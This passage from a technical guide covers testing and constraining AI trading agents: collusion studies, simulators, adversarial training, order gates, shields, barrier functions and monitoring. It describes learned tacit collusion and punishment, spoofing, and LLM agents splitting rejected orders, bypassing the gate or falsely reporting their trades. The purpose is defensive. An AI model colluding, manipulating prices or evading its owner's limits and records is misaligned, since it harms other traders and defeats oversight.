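Two learning agents can also develop a harmful pattern together. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two agents know what an asset is worth and trade on that knowledge. The more they trade, the closer the price moves to the true value, and the less profit remains for either. If both trade less, both earn more. In a standard version of this market, each member of a cartel would trade about a quarter less and earn 12.5% more than if the two competed, according to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026).

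The agents in the 2025 study could not communicate. Each observed only the last price, the last asset's value, the current value and its own profits. They still earned more than competitors would, in two ways.

When others did little random trading and many investors ignored news, the agents learned to deter each other from trading aggressively. Both traded cautiously as long as the last price suggested that the other had too. After a price that suggested aggressive trading, both traded aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to break from caution.

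When random trading was high, the cause was an error in learning. Suppose aggressive trading earns $10 on average and cautious trading earns $8, but luck can add or subtract $100. An agent that trades aggressively and loses $90 rates that action poorly and stops using it, so it never corrects its estimate. After a lucky result, the agent repeats the action and corrects its estimate. Over time, the agents stop trading aggressively, and each profits from the other's mistake. Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

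Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and, by the study's own account, there was none. The distinction matters for the law, which mostly looks for communication or shared intent, but other traders pay the same price whatever the behavior is called.

In slides on the study, Yang (2025) raises a more practical objection, asking whether real agents would train for as long as the simulated ones, with enough data and under stable conditions. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade per second, 20 million periods is more than three years of trading and 50 billion is about 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their agents in simulators, which can run many periods quickly. But two rival firms would each train against simulated opponents,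 so their agents would first meet in the live market, with no shared history from which to learn a threat.

Newer algorithms learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that agents setting shop prices could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, the learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. However, cheating is much easier to spot in a shop-price model than in a financial market, because there is no random trading to hide what a rival did.

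Tran and Yu tested directly for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and kept all random draws the same in both versions, so any difference in the rival's behaviour was a response to the forced trade. Learning traders had closed 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel, yet the rival did not react and cheating was profitable. The learning error explained the result, which disappeared when the agents also updated their estimates for actions they had not taken. This doesn't refute the threat mechanism, because the test market appears to lack the news-insensitive investors that the mechanism requires.

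Tran and Yu also tested language models. A small model trained against copies of itself learned to set its order equal to the asset value in its prompt, which happened to earn cartel-level profits in one version of the market. It would have placed the same order without a rival. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with no training for the task, traded close to the competitive level.

The strongest evidence for punishment in trading comes from Koulouris and Campajola's study of execution agents. Two agents each had to sell 100 units in ten steps, and each could remember the day's prices and its own trades. In all ten pairs, both agents achieved lower costs than competing sellers would by delaying their sales. When the experimenters forced one agent to make a different first trade that would otherwise have lowered its costs, the other sold faster over the next few steps. In all 10,000 paired tests, the first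 agent lost more from this response than it gained from the different trade.

That market had almost no random price changes, and the extra sales were well below one unit per step. In a real market, ordinary price movements would probably hide both the deviation and the response. The pairs had also trained together for 40,000 simulated days. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most research on algorithmic collusion concerns two firms, while theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder to sustain with more competitors. Collusion also depends on the learning rule. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) identifies one class of agents that cannot collude, but shows that low regret about past choices, a well-known property of learning algorithms, is not enough to prevent collusion.

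Punishment between independently built trading agents therefore remains unproven, while the learning error is a realistic risk for a single developer. Both raise the owner's profit, so a profit test will not reveal them, but the forced-trade test can. If rivals retaliate and the forced trade loses money, the agents have learned to punish such trades. If nobody reacts and the trade makes money, the agent has wrongly given up on a better action, and its designer should make it retry abandoned actions.

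### Why a replay is not enough

A replay leaves out the agent's effect on prices and can also let the agent trade against the same orders twice. Suppose the record shows buyers for 400 shares at $20.00 in two consecutive snapshots. If the agent sells 400 shares in the first, the replay still offers it the same buyers in the second. A designer can remove those buyers and use a formula to lower later prices, which corrects for average market impact, but no formula can recover how other traders would have responded to the sale.

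A replay hides the behaviour that most needs testing. False orders never move the price in a replay, so spoofing earns nothing and costs a little in fees. Byrd's agent would not have learned to spoof there, and an agent that had learned to spoof elsewhere would only look inefficient. Retaliation between agents cannot appear either. Replays are still useful for finding software faults, checking how often the limits trigger and testing orders that are tiny compared with the market.

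Agent-based simulators avoid this problem because their programmed traders can react to the agent. One such simulator is ABIDES, an open-source program that Byrd helped write and that Ataiefard and Hemmati used for their attacks. It also gives each trader its own delay in receiving market data and sending orders.

The responses are only as realistic as the programmed traders. The spoofing profits in Byrd's market came almost entirely from ten traders who trusted the order book. The agent's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while theirs took at least 21 microseconds. Against more sceptical or faster traders, the agent might have learned a different strategy. Simulated profits are therefore a poor forecast of real ones, but even a crude simulation can reveal that an agent is able to find a harmful strategy. A designer should vary the number, speed and rules of the other traders,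 and compare the simulator's bid–ask gaps, volumes and market impact with real data.

### Train against an opponent

Programmed traders do not search for the agent's weaknesses. Adversarial training adds a second learner that does. In the early example for market making, Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set up a game in which every dollar the market maker gained was a dollar lost to an opponent. They compared three kinds of training:

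- *Fixed*: the market's behaviour never changed.
- *Random*: price drift, the rate of incoming orders and their sensitivity to price took new random values every day.
- *Strategic*: the opponent chose those three values at every step, within the same ranges, and could see how many shares the market maker held.

For a single step, the opponent's best choice is to make the price drift down as fast as the range allows if the market maker holds shares, and up as fast as it allows if the market maker owes shares. This makes any position expensive, so the market maker learns to keep its position small even though its reward contains no penalty for a large one. Spooner and Savani report that strategic training beat both alternatives on standard measures, including return relative to risk, whether or not the test included an opponent.

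The agent trained against an opponent did better than the one trained on random values, even though both trained on the same ranges. The opponent produces the worst drift every time the position is largest, which random values rarely do.

Later work has changed what the opponent and the market maker can do. According to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024), Gašperov and Kostanjčar built an opponent in 2021 that moves the market maker's own quotes. In *Robust Market Making* (2025), the market maker can also refuse to quote, which lets it avoid trading when any quote would lose money.

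An opponent that controls the whole market's drift can do so for free, whereas a real spoofer needs capital and risks having its false orders filled. If the opponent is too strong, the agent may learn that the only safe policy is not to trade. If the opponent's ranges are too narrow, the agent is robust only within them. To simulate attacks through the order book, the opponent should be another trader in a simulator such as ABIDES, with a budget, fees and losses when its false orders are filled. The designer should keep at least one differently built opponent out of training and use it only for the final test, because an agent can learn to beat one opponent without becoming harder for others to exploit.

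### From simulation to live orders

Each kind of test leaves something out, so the order below starts with the cheapest and adds real conditions step by step.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded days | Software faults, missing data, limits that trigger too often | Anyone's reaction to the agent | The gate blocks every deliberately bad order |
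| Agent-based simulation | Manipulation, retaliation, weaknesses that an opponent can find | Behaviour that the simulated traders lack | Results hold with unfamiliar traders and opponents |
| Paper trading | Late prices, real news, outages, unusual market hours | Market impact and whether orders would really trade | Decisions match those in simulation for the same inputs |
| Live trading with tiny limits | Real trades, fees, broker rejections, record errors | Attacks that pay only against larger orders | Costs are close to the simulator's forecast |
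| Larger limits in steps | Market impact and attention from other traders | Conditions that have not yet occurred | No unexplained loss or breach at the current size |

In paper trading, the agent receives live data, but software simulates its fills and no orders reach the market. The results are easy to overinterpret because the simulated fills can be wrong. For example, if a limit order is waiting behind 500 shares and only 300 trade, a real order would still be waiting, but a poorly written paper-trading program will report it as filled.

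Small live trades may not attract adversaries. A firm that gains one cent a share by trading ahead of the agent earns only $10 on 1,000 shares, so it may not bother until the agent trades more. A clean record at 1% of the intended size therefore provides little evidence about adversaries at full size, so the limits should rise in several steps, perhaps doubling each time.

The sequence also has to restart when the agent changes. ESMA's reasons to consider new tests include retraining, a new data feed, a new exchange or type of asset, and changes to risk thresholds or the kill switch. Firms must record and approve every material change. For an LLM agent, a provider's update to the underlying model should count as one, even if the owner has not changed the instructions. Firms must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

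### What 100 clean days prove

Suppose the agent trades for 100 days without a failure, where a failure is any event that the owner has defined in advance, such as an attempted breach of a hard limit. If the true chance of failure is p per day and the days are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^100. To find the highest p that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

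(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

An agent that fails on about 3% of days, or seven times in a 252-day trading year, still has a 5% chance of passing a test of 100 days without a failure. After n days without a failure, the upper bound on the daily failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one day in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 days without a failure, or 12 years of trading. A single failure in the 100-day test raises the bound from about 3% to about 4.7%.

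Real trading days are not independent. If markets were calm throughout the test, the 100 days may contain little more information than 20 independent days, and 20 days without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 14%. The calculation also assumes that p is constant, but p changes when the agent is retrained or an adversary finds a weakness. A simulation can produce 3,000 days overnight, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated market.

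Since testing cannot show that failures are rare enough, the limits have to keep them affordable. With a daily loss limit of $10,000, a 3% failure rate could cost roughly $75,000 a year. With a $500 limit for the first 100 live days, the same rate would cost about $1,500 in total, plus whatever the agent loses before a stop takes effect.

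## Check every order before it reaches the market

A limit keeps the losses from a failure affordable only if the order gate enforces it on every order. The gate's designer has to decide what happens to an order that breaks a rule, and has to know which limits the gate can guarantee, because some depend on what the market does after the order is sent.

### Reject, clip or project

Suppose an agent is selling the same stock on two exchanges, with a participation cap of 10% on each. The gate forecasts that 40,000 shares will trade on the first exchange and 10,000 on the second over the next five minutes, so it permits sales of 4,000 and 1,000. The agent proposes 5,000 and 1,500.

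Both orders exceed their caps, so a gate that *rejects* oversized orders sends neither. The agent sells nothing in that interval, although it could have sold 5,000 shares within the rules. A gate that *clips* oversized orders reduces each one to its cap and sends orders for 4,000 and 1,000 shares. The agent leaves the remaining 1,500 shares for a later interval.

A gate that *projects* replaces the proposal with the nearest permitted one. When each limit applies to a single number, as here, projection and clipping give the same result. They differ when one limit covers several numbers. Suppose the owner also caps the combined sale at 4,500 shares. The clipped orders total 5,000, so the gate has to cut them further.

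| Method | First exchange | Second exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Clip, then shrink both orders by the same percentage | 3,600 | 900 |
| Project, measuring distance in shares | 4,000 | 500 |
| Project, measuring distance as a percentage of each proposed order | 3,500 | 1,000 |

Both projections find the nearest result, but they measure distance in different units. When distance is measured in shares, the gate cuts 1,000 shares from each order, which is two thirds of the smaller one. Neither result is necessarily the cheapest way to sell 4,500 shares, because the calculation ignores which exchange has the better price.

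Clipping and projection are appropriate when the agent chose the right trade but the wrong size, which is plausible if it tries to sell 5,000 shares against a cap of 4,000. An order to sell 500,000 shares is more likely to come from a fault, and clipping it would still sell 4,000 shares by mistake. A sensible rule is to clip orders up to, say, twice the limit and to reject anything larger with an alert. The rule should also reject orders for forbidden stocks and transfers to unknown addresses, since there is no "nearest" permitted stock or address to substitute.

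Clipping can also create a risk the agent tried to avoid. If the agent buys 1,000 shares of one stock and sells 1,000 of a similar stock to offset the risk, a gate that cuts only the purchase to 400 leaves the account much more exposed to a rise in the second stock. The gate should cut both orders in proportion or reject both. It must also report to the agent the order it actually sent, or the agent may record 5,000 shares as sold when the exchange received an order for 4,000.

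### When the volume forecast is wrong

The 4,000-share cap depends on a forecast of trading volume. If only 30,000 shares trade on the first exchange, including the agent's 4,000, the agent accounts for 13.3% of the volume and breaks the 10% limit, even though the gate worked as designed.

One remedy is to use a lower volume forecast. If volume falls below 28,000 shares in only one interval out of 20, a cap of 2,800 shares reduces breaches to about that rate but slows the sale by 30%. Another is to release the order in small pieces as other people trade. To keep its sales to 10% of total volume, the agent may sell one share for every nine that others have already traded, so it may sell 1,000 shares after others have traded 9,000.

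This second method keeps the agent's cumulative share within the cap if the volume data are right. However, the agent's sales may cause others to trade more, which then allows the agent to sell faster. This danger is associated with the volume-linked selling in the US market crash of May 2010. The gate therefore also needs a fixed maximum per interval.

### Shields that plan ahead

A check on the current order can miss a breach that has not yet happened but can no longer be avoided. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* to prevent this, computing it in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of everything the environment might do.

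One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one or two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks any command to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The tank still has room at that point, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres.

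To find such thresholds, the method treats control as a game against the environment:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state from which the environment could force the system into a marked state, whatever the controller does.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new states.
4. Permit only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that must hold no shares at the close. Suppose its participation cap allows it to sell 2,000 shares per interval. If ten intervals will remain after a purchase, the agent can sell at most 20,000 shares before the close, so the shield must block any purchase that would raise its position above 20,000. With five intervals left, the maximum is 10,000. A fixed position limit of 50,000 shares would let the agent buy more than it could sell in time in both cases.

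Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that can act before the agent, supplying a list of safe actions, or after it, replacing an unsafe choice. In both cases it interferes only when an action could lead to a breach under the model. The replacement in their construction is any fixed safe action, not necessarily the one nearest to the agent's choice. The agent can also rank several actions, such as "sell 5,000, sell 3,000, wait", and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

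The proof of safety applies only to environments that fit the model. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the construction treats the game as won, and the proof guarantees nothing after that. Nobody can state the largest possible fall in a share price as confidently as an engineer can measure the largest flow through a pipe.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) say that shields are still uncommon in reinforcement learning because convenient tools are lacking and building the model takes skill. Their software, TempestPy, helps with the first problem. For each action, it calculates the probability of an eventual breach if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold the user chooses.

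It can also treat other participants as opponents who always make the most damaging move. For a trading agent, assuming this is better than relying on historical frequencies, although the designer still has to list the opponents' possible moves. The demonstrations use small grid-world puzzles, which are far simpler than an order book.

A risk threshold applies to each action separately, so it does not cap the total risk. Suppose the threshold is 5% and each of 20 successive actions carries an independent 5% chance of an immediate breach. The shield permits all of them, because each calculation assumes safe behaviour afterwards, yet the chance of at least one breach is 64%. If every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one. A designer who needs a hard limit should set the threshold to zero and specify what happens when no action qualifies.

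### A shield tested on trade execution

*Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) reports the most direct test of a shield on a trading agent. The test used ABIDES, the simulator also used in the spoofing experiments, to create two exchanges trading the same stock, each with a market maker. The other traders included 1,000 who traded at random, 100 who traded on an estimate of the stock's value and ten who followed price trends.

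The agent had to sell 100,000 shares in a day. Every minute, it chose how many to offer on each exchange and the lowest price it would accept. The shield capped each quantity at 10% of estimated volume and raised any price that was too far below the best bid. Unlike the water-tank shield, it did not plan ahead.

The agent trained for 4,000 simulated days, with a penalty whenever it proposed a breach, even though the shield blocked it. Borjigin and He then compared five strategies on 100 new days. They measured cost as implementation shortfall in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

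| Strategy | Average cost | Standard deviation | Largest share of a minute's volume | Reported breaches per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Learned agent without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Sales in proportion to expected volume | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Equal sales every minute | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Market orders for everything at once | 5.50 | 4.5 | About 100% | 0 |

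The shield appeared to add 0.10 basis points to trading costs, or $20 on a $2 million order, but the difference was not statistically significant. Costs also varied less from day to day with the shield. If these results carry over to real markets, a 10% cap provides protection at little cost for an order of this size.

The shield mattered even though training had penalised breaches. In one test, the experimenters switched it off halfway through the day. When volume surged on one exchange, the agent sold about 20% of that minute's volume. The penalty alone did not prevent this because the agent got slightly better prices by doing so. A policy that has traded within a limit for months may exceed it as soon as the shield fails.

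Borjigin and He also varied the cap:

| Participation cap | Cost in basis points |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 3.5 |
| 10% | 2.15 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 30% | About 1.9 |
| 50% | About 1.85 |

Raising the cap from 5% to 10% saved about 1.35 basis points, or $270 on a $2 million order. Raising it from 10% to 50% saved only another $60. These figures are specific to this simulated market, but an owner can run the same sweep before choosing a cap. It makes sense to set the cap near the point where raising it further saves little.

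### Problems with the evidence

The result of no breaches is less informative than it looks, because the shield calculates its cap from an estimate of volume. The agent's true share can therefore exceed 10%, as in the example with 30,000 shares. If the experimenters counted breaches against the same estimate, the count had to be zero, whatever the agent's true share was.

The last row of the results raises a more serious doubt because it lists no breaches for a strategy that took nearly all of a minute's volume and so must have exceeded the 10% cap. Either the breach count did not apply to that strategy or it contains an error. The largest recorded share, 9.8%, is better evidence that the shield worked, provided it refers to actual volume.

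The margins of error do not fit the other figures either. With a standard deviation of 1.8 over 100 days, the 95% margin around the shielded agent's average should be about 0.35 basis points, but the paper gives 0.10. The printed margins therefore make the averages look more precise than they are. The significance tests may still be sound, because comparing strategies on the same simulated days can reveal small differences.

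In Borjigin and He's stress test, raising the delay between the agent and the exchanges from 50 to 500 milliseconds increased the shielded agent's cost to about 2.55 basis points, compared with about 2.4 for the volume-based strategy. This contradicts their statement that the agent still clearly beat the baselines. However, the volume-based strategy had an unfair advantage because it used the simulation's volume pattern in advance.

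The experiments also leave out the two situations in which a participation cap is most likely to hurt. One is a market too thin for the agent to finish its order. With a 10% cap and a day's volume of 800,000 shares, the agent can sell only 80,000 of its 100,000 shares. Borjigin and He suggest an emergency override with human approval. That approval would have to come from outside the trading desk for the cap to remain a hard limit.

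Rivals who know about the cap could use it to predict how long a large sale will last, then sell ahead of that sale. Borjigin and He raise this possibility, but their simulation included no adversarial traders.

### Proving that the agent kept to its limits

A firm may want to show a client or regulator that its agent obeyed the rules without revealing its strategy. Borjigin and He propose using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about secret data without disclosing the data. At the end of each trading day, the software would run a fixed set of checks on the agent's secret orders and the public market data, testing whether the quantity in every minute was at most 10% of volume and the price was within its bound. An outsider could then verify the resulting proof, which would be only a few hundred bytes long.

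They did not build this. They checked the trading logs in the ordinary way and passed them to a mock verifier, so the experiments don't show how long real proofs would take or whether the system would work. They estimate that proofs for a full day of trading would take between a few seconds and a minute.

Even a working proof would show only that the *submitted* records pass the checks. If the firm leaves out an order, the remaining records may still pass. If the volume figures are estimates, the proof shows only that the agent complied with those estimates. To fix both problems, the proof would have to cover a complete list of orders from the broker or exchange, along with the volumes that actually traded. Since the proof arrives after the market closes, it cannot replace the gate.

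### Control barrier functions

A participation cap applies to one interval, but drawdown builds up over many days. By the time drawdown reaches its limit, the agent may be unable to sell fast enough to prevent further losses. A control barrier function makes the gate act earlier.

The designer first defines a function h(x) of the account's state x that is positive when the account is inside its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a 10% drawdown limit, h is 10% minus the current drawdown. The gate then requires every order to satisfy

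h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) × h(x_t), with α between 0 and 1

where x_t is the state now and x_{t+1} the state after the next step. In words, the remaining margin may shrink by at most the fraction α in one step. If h starts at or above zero and the condition holds at every step, h can never become negative. A small α makes the gate intervene early, while α = 1 lets the agent use up the whole margin at once.

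Suppose an account has peaked at $1,000,000 and is now worth $950,000. Its drawdown is 5%, so h is five percentage points. With α = 0.1, the next value of h must be at least 4.5 points, so drawdown may rise to 5.5% and the account may lose up to $5,000. The next price is unknown, so the gate uses a pessimistic forecast. If that forecast is a 1% fall, the agent may hold at most $500,000 of stock. A proposed holding of $600,000 would have to be cut by $100,000.

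With one stock, the gate can solve this by division. With many stocks and several limits, it solves a quadratic program, which finds the permitted set of trades with the smallest total squared change from the agent's proposal:

minimise Σ wᵢ × (uᵢ − ûᵢ)² subject to every limit

Here ûᵢ is the trade the agent proposed in stock i, uᵢ is the trade the gate will send, and wᵢ is the weight on the difference between them. This is again a projection, with the weights putting changes in different stocks on a common scale. If the limits are simple enough, standard software can solve it in milliseconds.

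### Tail-Safe and its assumptions

*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) applies this method to an agent that hedges a portfolio exposed to the S&P 500 share index and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. The agent trains to reduce its conditional value at risk. A quadratic program then checks each trade against barrier conditions, a cap on how quickly trades may change, and a band within which small hedging errors need no correction. Another rule blocks trades in the opposite direction to a set of pricing signals.

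Each time the program changes an order, it records which limits applied, which was tightest and how much the final trade differed from the proposed one. This record is a practical advantage over a penalty in training, because a person can see why the program cut the agent's order from 1,000 contracts to 600.

Zhang proves that an account that starts inside its limits stays there, provided the gate adds a large enough safety margin. The margin must cover the largest possible error in the forecast of the next state, multiplied by the effect of that error on h. The proof also requires that the quadratic program has a solution.

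Sometimes the program has no solution, for example when one limit requires a large sale and another forbids it. It can then break a barrier condition by an amount called slack, at a heavy penalty. Zhang reports no breaches of hard constraints whenever the program had a solution with zero slack, but that nearly follows from the definition of zero slack. A more useful figure would be how often slack was needed, which the paper describes only as "rare". When slack is needed, the software penalises the agent and logs the event, but does not guarantee that the limits hold.

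The tests used synthetic markets with simplified trading costs. Compared with a baseline that used only the quadratic program, Tail-Safe had smaller losses on the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes and similar results elsewhere. Removing the focus on large losses from training left the hard limits intact but increased the losses in those worst outcomes. The paper reports only the direction of change for that comparison, so it does not show whether the benefit would justify the extra complexity.

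No simulated trader tried to deceive the agent, and Zhang warns that "safety guarantees are not security guarantees". For random disturbances, the companion paper, *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (Zhang, 2025), makes the weaker claim that the account stays within its limits "with high probability".

### A drawdown barrier in four stock markets

In *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026) tested a drawdown barrier on historical prices. They trained an agent to trade 30 stocks once a day in each of the US, UK, Indian and Taiwanese markets. The test period ran from January 2024 to September 2025.

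Before each trade, the gate forecasts a return for every stock by taking its average daily return over the past 20 days and subtracting one standard deviation. It then calculates what the account would be worth after those returns and applies the barrier condition with α = 0.1. If the proposed trades fail, it substitutes the nearest trades that pass.

For the Dow Jones stocks, the barrier reduced the maximum drawdown from 25.9% to 18.0%. The total return was 54.0% with the barrier and 53.0% without it. According to the study's text, removing the barrier increased the return, but its table shows the reverse. Either way, the barrier reduced drawdown by much more than it changed the return, so it looks worthwhile in this market.

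The barrier did not keep drawdown low everywhere. In Taiwan, the agent with the barrier had a maximum drawdown of 28.4%, well above 20%, the loosest limit Orra and colleagues tried in their Dow experiments. On the Dow, buying and holding the stocks had a maximum drawdown of 15.9%, lower than that of the agent with the barrier, but earned much less.

The forecast is the weak point because it can underestimate losses. If a stock's daily returns follow a normal distribution, they are more than one standard deviation below average on about one day in six. Assuming that all 30 stocks fall by that much at once adds some caution, because they rarely all have a bad day together, but they do in a market-wide shock. The standard deviation is also small after twenty calm days, so the gate permits the largest positions then, even if a sudden fall is about to follow.

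### How a price gap defeats the barrier

The account in the earlier example has a peak of $1,000,000, a value of $950,000 and a 10% drawdown limit. After a calm month, the pessimistic forecast is a fall of 0.8%. The agent holds $600,000 of one stock, so the forecast loss is $4,800. This is within the permitted $5,000, so the gate approves the position.

The company reports bad news overnight, and the stock opens 12% lower. The account loses $72,000 and is now worth $878,000, a drawdown of 12.2%. No order could have prevented this loss once the market had closed.

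The proof for Tail-Safe explains the failure. A 12% forecast error on a $600,000 position equals 7.2% of the account's peak value, but only five percentage points of margin, or $50,000, remained. To survive the 12% gap, the account could have held at most $50,000 ÷ 12%, or about $417,000 of the stock. For a 20% gap, the maximum is $250,000. A gate can enforce such a cap alongside the barrier, basing it on the largest gap the owner wants to survive instead of on recent volatility.

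The gap also leaves the gate without a valid action. The margin is now −2.2 percentage points, and the barrier condition requires it to recover to at least −1.98. But selling everything would leave it at −2.2, or slightly worse after fees. If the forecast return is positive, the condition can require the agent to hold more stock to earn the recovery. The designer therefore needs a separate rule for accounts already past the limit, such as permitting only orders that reduce a position.

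### What a guarantee needs

A gate controls orders, not prices or other people's trades. This determines how strong a guarantee it can give.

| Limit | What the gate must know | Strongest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | The order | No larger order passes through the gate |
| Position | Current holdings and every unfilled order | No order can take the position past the limit, if both records are complete |
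| Participation | Volume that has not traded yet | The share stays within the cap if volume is at least as high as assumed |
| Drawdown | The next price at which the agent can sell | Drawdown stays within the limit if prices fall no further than assumed |

The position guarantee depends on accurate holdings, so the gate needs its own connection to the broker. It also depends on counting orders in flight. If the limit leaves room for 1,000 more shares, two copies of the gate may each approve an order for 1,000 at the same moment. The copies must therefore share one count and reserve shares in it before sending an order. When an agent replaces an order for 1,000 shares with one for 600, the gate should count 1,600 until it receives confirmation that the first order is no longer open.

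At least one safe action must always exist, and doing nothing is not necessarily safe. The agent holding $600,000 of stock may need to sell about $183,000 of it to prepare for a 12% gap. At $20 a share, that is nearly 9,200 shares. If the participation cap allows 4,000 per interval, the sale takes three intervals, and until it is complete the agent cannot satisfy both the cap and the limit on gap losses. The owner has to decide in advance which limit to relax. Otherwise, the choice depends on the quadratic program's penalty weights, which may have been set by someone who never considered this case.

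An approved sell order may not find enough buyers. If buyers want only 1,500 shares within the price collar, the rest of the order waits while the price may continue to fall. Any limit that relies on selling in time must therefore be based on an estimate of how many shares the market can absorb on a bad day. In a thinly traded stock, a low position cap is safer than a plan to sell quickly.

The agent must not be able to change or bypass the gate. The gate should run under a separate account, and the agent should have no other route to the market, such as a browser logged in to the owner's brokerage account. If the gate crashes, new orders should stop instead of going through unchecked.

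### Why an instruction is not a limit

The owner of an LLM agent can write "never sell more than 1,000 shares" in its instructions. The model will probably comply most of the time, but it processes that sentence together with everything else it reads, including text from an adversary. It can also misread its balance, as the crypto agent that gave away its tokens did. Breaking a written instruction does not trigger a warning, so the instruction is weaker than a soft limit.

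A gate can add the missing limit without changing the model. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield placed after the agent works with a fixed policy, and the agent does not need to know about it. All the trading tests above used policies trained by reinforcement learning, so they do not show how well an LLM agent would trade behind a gate. The guarantee still applies to an LLM agent because the gate checks the order, not the reasoning behind it.

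LLM agents need some extra checks. The model should return its order in fixed fields, and the gate should reject an order with a missing or unreadable field instead of filling in a value. Requiring both a number of shares and an approximate dollar value also helps. If the model writes 20,000 shares instead of $20,000 worth, the two fields probably won't match and the gate can reject the order. If the order includes a stop-loss price, the gate should check that too and count the sale it may trigger.

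The model reads each rejection, which can affect the orders it sends next. If the gate rejects an order to sell 5,000 shares because the maximum is 1,000, the agent may send five separate orders instead. A cumulative limit blocks these, but repeated rejections are also a sign that something is wrong. After three in a row, for example, the gate could refuse all new orders from the agent until a person has reviewed the rejections.

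Some rules, such as a smaller order limit for unconfirmed news, depend on facts about the input. The gate cannot enforce such a rule if the model decides which news counts as confirmed, because a fake story that fools the model would then get the larger limit. Ordinary software should attach the source and confirmation status before the model reads the text, and pass them to the gate separately. The gate should not be a second language model, because a fake story could fool that model too.

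## Watch the agent while it trades

An order gate passes any order that follows its rules, including those in all 200 losing round trips that false orders caused in the earlier example. A monitor can detect that kind of loss because it examines many orders together, along with the records and data behind them. It can also detect when the gate has stopped working.

### What to measure

| Signal | What a change may mean | A harmless cause |
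|---|---|---|
| Difference between the agent's records and the broker's | A lost trade report, tampering, or orders sent by another route | A trade report still on its way |
| Orders and cancellations per minute | A software loop, or a pattern that resembles spoofing | A volatile market |
| Slippage compared with forecast | False orders, someone trading ahead of the agent, or an outdated policy | Thin trading before a holiday |
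| Largest holding as a share of the account | The same error behind many trades | A rise in that stock's price |
| Share of orders the gate changes or rejects | A faulty policy or a wrong position record | A limit that someone has just lowered |
| Age of data, and differences between feeds | An outage or a manipulated price | A brief delay at one exchange |
| Distance from training conditions | Decisions in states the agent never practised | A new but orderly market |

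A drop in the gate's interventions can also signal a problem. If the gate normally changes 2% of orders and has changed none since noon, the agent may be behaving well, or its orders may be bypassing the gate. The monitor can check by comparing the number of orders the gate passed with the number the broker received. If the gate passed 118 and the broker received 120, two orders bypassed the gate.

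A market can be unfamiliar even when every input is within its usual range. Suppose that heavy volume usually came with a narrow bid–ask gap in the training data, with a correlation ρ of −0.8. Let x be the current volume and y the current gap, each measured in standard deviations above its training average. The Mahalanobis distance D takes the correlation into account:

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

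If volume is two standard deviations above average and the gap is two below, D² is 4.4. If both are two above, D² is 40. For normally distributed inputs, only 1% of training states would exceed 9.2. A high value means that earlier test results are weak evidence about what the agent will do, though it does not prove that the agent will make a mistake.

### Reconcile the records first

Several of these signals are meaningless if the records are wrong. An agent's report of its own trades may be false, so monitoring must use records that the agent cannot write to. Reconciliation compares the agent's records with the broker's. The monitor, like the gate, should fetch the broker's records over its own connection.

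The comparison should cover trades, holdings, cash and open orders. Suppose the agent bought 100 shares and later sold them, but its software missed both reports. The holdings still match, but the list of trades does not, and neither does the cash if the prices differed. If the agent loses track of an open order, that order won't change holdings or cash until it trades.

The broker's records and the agent's rarely describe the same instant. If the broker's snapshot shows 5,000 shares and the agent's record a moment later shows 4,600, a sale of 400 shares in between would explain the difference. The monitor should match trades by their identification numbers and raise an alarm if a difference remains unexplained after, say, two seconds. A longer wait prevents some false alarms but lets a real fault go undetected for longer. The monitor must also account for events such as stock splits, which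 can double a holding overnight without any trade.

### Rules over sequences of events

Some faults consist of permitted actions in the wrong order. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues) describes such faults with four patterns, each with a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The trading examples below are illustrations.

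| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | □¬A | The agent never sends money out of the account (A) |
| Universality | □A | The price in use is always less than ten seconds old (A) |
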